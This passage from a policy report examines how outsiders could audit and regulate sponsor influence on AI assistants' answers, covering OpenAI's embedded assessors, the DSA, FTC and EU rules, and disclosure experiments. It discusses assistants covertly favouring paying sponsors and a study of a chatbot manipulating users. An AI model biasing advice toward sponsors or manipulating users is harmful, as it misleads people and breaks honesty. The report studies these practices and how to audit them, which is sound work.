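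OpenAI's terms for outside assessors show what a sponsor audit might be able to negotiate. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI says assessors can receive model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code, training data and technical documents, depending on what each evaluation needs. An auditor looking for sponsor influence would need much of this material, along with contracts and payment records, which the list doesn't include. The closest thing to a check of training rewards is METR's access to records of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from scores for its answers.

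The access is narrower than OpenAI first suggested. Sam Altman promised "employee-like access" in September, but critics in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) said that only two of the groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on an approved list. That would seriously restrict a sponsor audit, because an engineer told to favour certain shops would be an excellent witness but might not speak freely if her employer had to know about the conversation first.

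Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public terms for an embedded assessment. Transluce's staff get six weeks, starting in early December. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access, but Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months and can also explain its limits publicly.

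Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers only its computing, equipment and workspace. OpenAI's rules for the programme also include conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Participants can still have close ties to OpenAI. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and says Goodfire's part of the programme looks much like contract work. An auditor of sponsor influence should disclose any business with advertisers as well as with the AI company.

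OpenAI can ask both Apollo and Transluce to redact confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI. That rule would matter little for a sponsor audit, because subscribers use released models. Redactions would do more harm, because the names of sponsors and the amounts they paid would be the best evidence and also the most confidential.

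These terms are still better than some earlier ones. METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve the post it published.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them. That is sensible for a security hole that criminals could exploit. In a sponsor audit, the auditors would have to report what the company had been doing before the fix, because subscribers would have already received months of biased advice.

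Sponsor influence could come and go with the shopping season, so a short audit might miss it. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every three months. The paper is about safety risks, but that schedule would suit audits of advertising just as well.

### Checks for advertisers and European regulators

Advertisers have begun to get independent checks of their own. In May, Asad Awan of OpenAI promised them third-party measurement. On 5 October, Integral Ad Science (IAS), which checks where ads appear, said it had begun supplying reports on ChatGPT to a selected group (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT Ads gains IAS brand safety measurement in closed pilot*).

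IAS's reports show a brand whether its ads appear beside suitable material. A mattress company, for example, might want to avoid a conversation about bedbugs. Like the old circulation audits, the reports give only advertisers an independent check. They don't examine whether the mattress company's spending changed ChatGPT's advice, and IAS didn't explain how it gets its data.

European law may eventually do more for users. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues report that on 31 August the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The DSA requires such services to assess and reduce *systemic risks*, including risks to consumer protection, and to pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

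DSA auditors have stronger legal backing than OpenAI's invited assessors. The company must give them access to relevant data and premises and answer their questions. They can't sell it related services in the year before or the year after the audit, or accept a fee that depends on the result. Their opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If it isn't positive, the company has a month to say how it will act on their recommendations or why it won't. The company must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it but can remove confidential information.

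The company chooses the auditor, however, and the auditor checks whether the company has met its legal duties. Those duties don't explicitly include keeping answers independent of sponsors. An auditor would probably test for this only if OpenAI listed sponsor influence as a systemic risk or relied on separating ads from answers to reduce one. Even then, the auditor might read OpenAI's description of the separation and check that the controls exist without asking ChatGPT any questions about products.

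| Check | What it examines | Who gets the results | Does it test answer independence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's embedded assessments | Alignment, safeguards and monitoring | OpenAI and the public, with redactions | No |
| IAS reports | Whether ads appear beside suitable material | Selected advertisers | No |
| DSA audits | Whether ChatGPT meets its duties under the Act | Regulators and the public, with redactions | Not by name, though an audit could include it |

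None of them currently tests whether the answers users get are independent of sponsors. The DSA's main duties start four months after designation, around the end of 2026, so the first audit of ChatGPT may not be finished until late 2027.

Researchers may be able to use the DSA sooner. Once a national regulator approves them, they can request internal data from a very large service to study systemic risks in the EU. They must be independent of commercial interests and protect the data, and the company can object if a request would expose trade secrets. A team running the mattress audit could ask OpenAI when each brand began advertising, how much it spent, and when OpenAI changed the model or its instructions. With those dates, the team could tell whether a brand's recommendations rose when its payments began or when OpenAI updated ChatGPT for everyone.

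## What companies must disclose about sponsors

Few subscribers will test an assistant with thousands of questions, and none can read the company's contracts with sponsors, so they depend on what the company tells them. In the United States and the European Union, a company generally must disclose a payment for recommending a particular product, such as a mattress, even on plans without ads. Subscribers also need to know whether money could have influenced unlabeled answers, but companies have much less of a duty to disclose that.

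### American rules on deception and paid recommendations

The FTC can act against businesses that deceive their customers. Under its test, a statement or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that would affect their decision. If an AI company sold a plan as ad-free but secretly moved a sponsor's mattress to the top of a list of recommendations, the FTC would have a strong case, even if the company had never promised independent answers.

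The FTC has brought a similar case before. LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products, called its rankings objective and said that payments didn't affect them. The FTC alleged that it sold higher positions to lenders. LendEDU settled in 2020 for $350,000.

The FTC also expects people who recommend products to disclose their ties to the sellers. *The next hype in social media advertising* explains that influencers must disclose any financial, work, personal or family connection with a brand. An assistant that calls a mattress "my pick" is making a similar recommendation, so a payment for it would probably need the same disclosure.

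FTC staff went further in 2002, when they asked search engines to label results that websites had paid to rank higher, and also to explain *paid inclusion*, in which a website pays to be among the pages that a search can find, with no promise of a high position. A similar notice would suit an assistant that searches only the catalogues of shops that pay, because the payments affect every answer, even when no single product deserves a label. But the staff's advice doesn't bind companies as a law does.

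The penalties are also weak. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It can order the company to stop, then seek more than $50,000 for each breach of the order. In 2021 the Supreme Court took away the FTC's main way of recovering customers' money through the courts.

Utah has a more specific law, in force since May 2025, for chatbots that offer something like therapy. When such a chatbot promotes a product, the company must say that it's an ad and disclose any agreement with a third party to promote or recommend the product. The company also can't target ads based on what people tell the chatbot, except ads for the chatbot itself. The law makes no exception for paid plans. However, it applies only if the company presents the chatbot as a source of mental health care or a reasonable person would believe it is one, so it may not cover a general assistant such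 as ChatGPT. The state can fine companies up to $2,500 per violation.

### Senator Markey's letters and bill

In January, Senator Edward Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, wrote to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Snap and xAI about ads in chatbots (Senator Markey's office, 2026). He asked OpenAI whether it had made, or planned to make, any commercial agreement "for advertising purposes" that would influence how ChatGPT is trained or what it recommends. He also asked OpenAI what it would tell users if such an agreement influenced an answer, and how it would check that the disclosure worked.

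These are the right questions for a subscriber, because they cover training as well as visible ads. But the phrase "for advertising purposes" would let a company leave out a discount that a publisher gave it in return for prominent links. Unlike a subpoena, a senator's letter also doesn't legally require an answer. In the letter, as published by his office, Senator Markey noted that the FTC had deleted guidance about companies exploiting people's attachment to chatbots. The deletion suggests that the agency has other priorities, though it doesn't change the law.

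Markey's bill, the Youth AI Privacy Act, covers only users under 18. According to his summary, *Youth AI Privacy Act*, it would bar companies from showing minors ads in chatbots, training models on their personal data or using that data to profile them. The FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs could enforce it. LegisLetter's *S. 4199* (2026) adds that the FTC would have a year to write the detailed rules. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill unanimously on 5 August, according to *Senator Markey Celebrates Unanimous Committee Passage of His Youth AI Privacy Act* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January, Markey will have to reintroduce it.

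The bill would not help an adult on ChatGPT Plus. State legislators have been more active. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 100 state chatbot bills from 2026, so companies may eventually face different rules in different states.

### European rules on paid rankings

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive fits AI assistants better than the American rules do. Since May 2022, it has required companies that provide search results to clearly disclose ads and any payments made specifically for a higher ranking. It defines ranking as the prominence a company gives to products, regardless of the technology used, so an assistant naming one mattress before another should count. The requirement applies to both free and paid plans.

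The word "specifically" can exclude fees that still affect ranking. When the EU added the ban, it explained that a shop pays for ranking if it accepts a higher commission that leads to a better position, but not if it pays a general listing fee. If OpenAI had charged its Instant Checkout fee in Europe, it might have argued that a uniform checkout fee wasn't a payment for ranking, even though offering checkout could help a shop rank higher.

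A 2019 EU regulation on platforms and their business users requires search engines to publish the main factors in their rankings and, if direct or indirect payments can affect a ranking, to explain how. This comes closer to what a subscriber needs, because the explanation covers the whole service and a user can learn about the payments without seeing a label on any result. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed repealing the regulation.

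### ChatGPT's status under the Digital Services Act

In August, ChatGPT became the first AI assistant designated under the EU's Digital Services Act, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. The threshold for designation is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT's search function has about 159 million. As of December 2026, the extra duties aren't yet due, because OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

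It is unclear how much of ChatGPT the EU requirements will cover. The European Commission called it a "hybrid service" that can search the web to answer a prompt, according to Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026), but many answers involve no search. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) argues that the chat function could still count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess. If regulators disagree, OpenAI could leave advice that comes from training alone, such as which mattress to buy, out of its risk assessment.

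Vermeulen and Lemoine also note that OpenAI will have to include its advertising system in its risk assessment and publish an archive of its ads. Under the DSA, such an archive must show each ad, who paid for it, when it ran, whether it targeted particular groups and how many people it reached. The company must keep each entry for a year after the ad last appears.

This would help with the mattress audit, because researchers could look up when a brand began advertising in Europe instead of watching dozens of free accounts to find out. The archive wouldn't show what the brand paid. It also wouldn't include commissions or licensing deals, because the DSA counts something as an ad only if someone pays specifically to promote it. Plus subscribers don't see ads, so the archive would list only ads shown to other people.

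The DSA's rule on labelling individual ads applies to online platforms such as Reddit and doesn't mention search engines. OpenAI must still label its European ads, because an older law, the E-Commerce Directive, requires online ads to be clearly identifiable. Breaking the DSA can cost a company up to 6% of its global annual revenue, according to Search Engine Journal. If OpenAI earns the $35 billion it expects in 2026, the maximum would be $2.1 billion, which is 6,000 times what LendEDU paid.

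| Rule | Main duty | Does it reach an ad-free plan? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US law on deception | Don't mislead customers about anything that affects their decisions | Yes | In force |
| Utah's 2025 law | Label ads and disclose the deals behind them | Yes, but only for mental health chatbots | In force |
| Youth AI Privacy Act | Don't show ads to minors in chatbots | Nothing for adults | Awaiting a vote of the full Senate at the last recorded step |
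| EU ban on hidden paid ranking | Disclose payments made specifically for a higher position | Yes | In force |
| EU regulation on platforms | Explain how payments affect rankings | Yes, for search engines | The Commission has proposed repeal |
| DSA | Publish an ad archive and assess risks | Risk assessment yes, archive no | ChatGPT's duties are due by January 2027 |

### What a label can't tell a subscriber

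Suppose an assistant recommends a mattress brand in 20 of every 100 answers, and in 26 after the brand signs a secret deal. Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, define commercial influence as this kind of difference:

P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is the product, u is the user's preferences and c is the situation. The first term is the chance that the assistant recommends the product with the sponsor's intervention, π, and the second is the chance without it. For the mattress, the difference is 0.26 − 0.20, or 6 percentage points.

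The deal produced six of the 26 recommendations, but nobody can tell which six. Labeling all 26 would cast doubt on 20 answers that would have been the same without the deal, and labeling none would hide the six it produced. To be accurate, the company has to disclose the deal's effect on the assistant as a whole, by saying that the brand pays the company and that the assistant recommends it more often as a result.

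Some sponsor influence leaves nothing in an answer to label. Qiu and Mei distinguish product mentions from three less visible effects: changing how an answer frames a subject, steering what users do next, and shaping their preferences over time. For example, an assistant can steer users toward buying a mattress by answering every complaint about a sagging one with a shopping list, without naming a sponsor. Qiu and Mei find that companies and researchers have concentrated on product mentions, which are the easiest kind of influence to detect and govern.

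### A disclosure for a paid plan

A more useful disclosure would describe the plan and everything that could influence its answers. The table shows what an imaginary company that runs ads only on its free plan might publish every three months about its $20 plan.

| Item | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Income by source | $600 million from subscribers, $4 million in commissions on their purchases, and $200 million from ads on the free plan |
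| Paying partners | A searchable list of 40,000 advertisers, 200 shops that pay commission and 20 publishers |
| Ranking factors | Price, reviews, delivery time and checkout; offering checkout moves a product up two places on average |
| Hidden instructions | Three changes that affected product advice, with the old and new wording |
| Signed statement | "No sponsor payment influenced this plan's answers" |

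These entries contradict one another. If only shops that pay commission can offer checkout, the ranking entry means that paying shops move up two places, and the signed statement is false. Most subscribers wouldn't notice, but a journalist or a rival company might, so the entries are more useful together than separately.

The company's financial auditors could check the income figures against its accounts. They would miss publishers' discounts, which aren't income, so the company should report those too. Splitting commissions by type of product would reveal problems that a total can make look small. Commissions of $4 million are less than 1% of what these subscribers pay, but if most of that came from mattress shops, it could matter a great deal to anyone asking about mattresses.

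The list of partners has a precedent in the United States, where drug and device makers must report their payments to doctors and the government publishes them in a searchable database. Sellers could check their own entries in an AI company's list, and researchers could compare it with the European ad archive. Sponsors might hide behind advertising agencies or subsidiaries, so the list should name the brand that benefits. It should also include what each payment depends on. Otherwise a subscriber who finds a hotel chain on the list can't tell whether the chain bought ads on the free plan or a better position in her own results.

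The size of a factor's effect on rankings matters more than the list of factors. OpenAI disclosed that checkout plays a role in its rankings, but not how large the effect is. If it published a figure, shops could test it by switching checkout on and off, and regulators could ask to run the code. An average might still mislead, because an average gain of two places could mean no change for most products and a jump from eleventh to first for a few. The model may also have preferences from training that no list of ranking factors would include.

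Anthropic has published the system prompts, or hidden instructions, for its Claude apps since 2024. Researchers can sometimes get a model to repeat its instructions and compare them with the published version. A company could mislead them by publishing its general instructions but not those for its shopping tools. Instructions can also favour sponsors without mentioning money. Muse's reported instruction to fill its top picks with well-known merchants would do this if Meta charged those merchants a fee. Companies may have good security reasons to withhold some wording, but they could show it to an auditor and publish it later.

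The signed statement makes a person responsible for the company's other disclosures. Since 2002, the heads of American public companies have had to certify their financial reports, and one who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. A false statement about sponsors could carry a fine for the company and a personal penalty for an executive who lied. An auditor with access to contracts and training records could check the statement, and an employee who knew it was false would have a specific claim to report.

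The sample wording is too vague, however. An executive can't know everything that influenced a model, and could sign in good faith while an engineer trained it on purchases. She can instead confirm specifically that the company kept sponsor payments and ad clicks out of training, instructions and ranking. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights suggests that regulators require strict separation between the teams that optimise ads and those that align the model with users' interests. An executive could certify that separation too, but an organisation chart alone would be weak evidence of it, because staff can still talk to one another.

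### Whether disclosure only lowers trust

Companies could object that these disclosures would make people distrust an assistant without helping them choose better, and there is some evidence for this. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment with 2,610 people, some of whom saw a warning that the AI tended to flatter its users. The warning slightly lowered their trust in the AI's morals and performance, but had limited effect on how much its advice influenced them. The study tested warnings about flattery rather than sponsors, but labels also had little effect in the Kindle experiment.

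Labels on ads inside AI-written text may fail because people overlook them. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Liao, Sun and Evans, 2026) tested sponsored content in AI search summaries on 303 people. Participants were less likely to recognise ads placed inside the summary, even with a disclosure, and those who didn't recognise an ad were more inclined to buy.

Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do seems to work better than just telling them it's an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) compared a plain "AI" label with a disclosure that the chatbot intended to persuade, in an experiment with 1,500 people. Disclosing the intent reduced persuasion, even though about a fifth of the people who saw that disclosure didn't correctly recall it afterwards.

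Lower trust is sometimes justified. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that exposed a chatbot's manipulative tactics as people used it. People with the interface rated the chatbot's good intentions at 3.51 on average, compared with 5.02 for those without it. The lower rating was more accurate, since the chatbot was manipulating them. After the researchers told both groups the truth, trust in AI generally fell in both, so hiding the manipulation had only delayed the loss of trust.

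Secrecy can also harm honest companies. In a February Ipsos survey, 63% of American adults said ads would make them trust AI search results less, according to Search Engine Journal's *Trust In AI Search Could Drop With Ads, Survey Shows*. Schneier on Security's *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?* noted, around the time OpenAI was preparing its ads, that many ChatGPT users already believed ordinary answers contained paid placements. A company that takes no money from sponsors needs a way to prove it, and a disclosure that outsiders can check would be more convincing than another promise.

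A more serious risk is that disclosure makes bias feel acceptable. In a 2005 experiment, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore had people estimate the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers who had seen it up close. Some advisers were paid more when the estimates were high. When the estimators knew this, the advisers exaggerated more, and the estimators didn't discount the advice enough to compensate. An AI company might similarly favour its sponsors more once it had disclosed them. Disclosure should therefore support a ban on sponsor influence, not replace it.

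Most of these experiments tested a notice that people saw while using a chatbot. The disclosure proposed here is mainly for auditors, journalists, regulators and large customers, who have time to compare its entries. Subscribers need something much shorter. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, 2026) found that a detailed notice about the use of AI lowered trust among 40 newspaper readers, while a single line didn't, and that both led readers to check sources more often. The sample was small and the subject wasn't advertising, but one line is about as much as most people will read before they pay. The sign-up page for a $20 plan could read: "We show no ads on this plan, but shops pay us when you buy through it."
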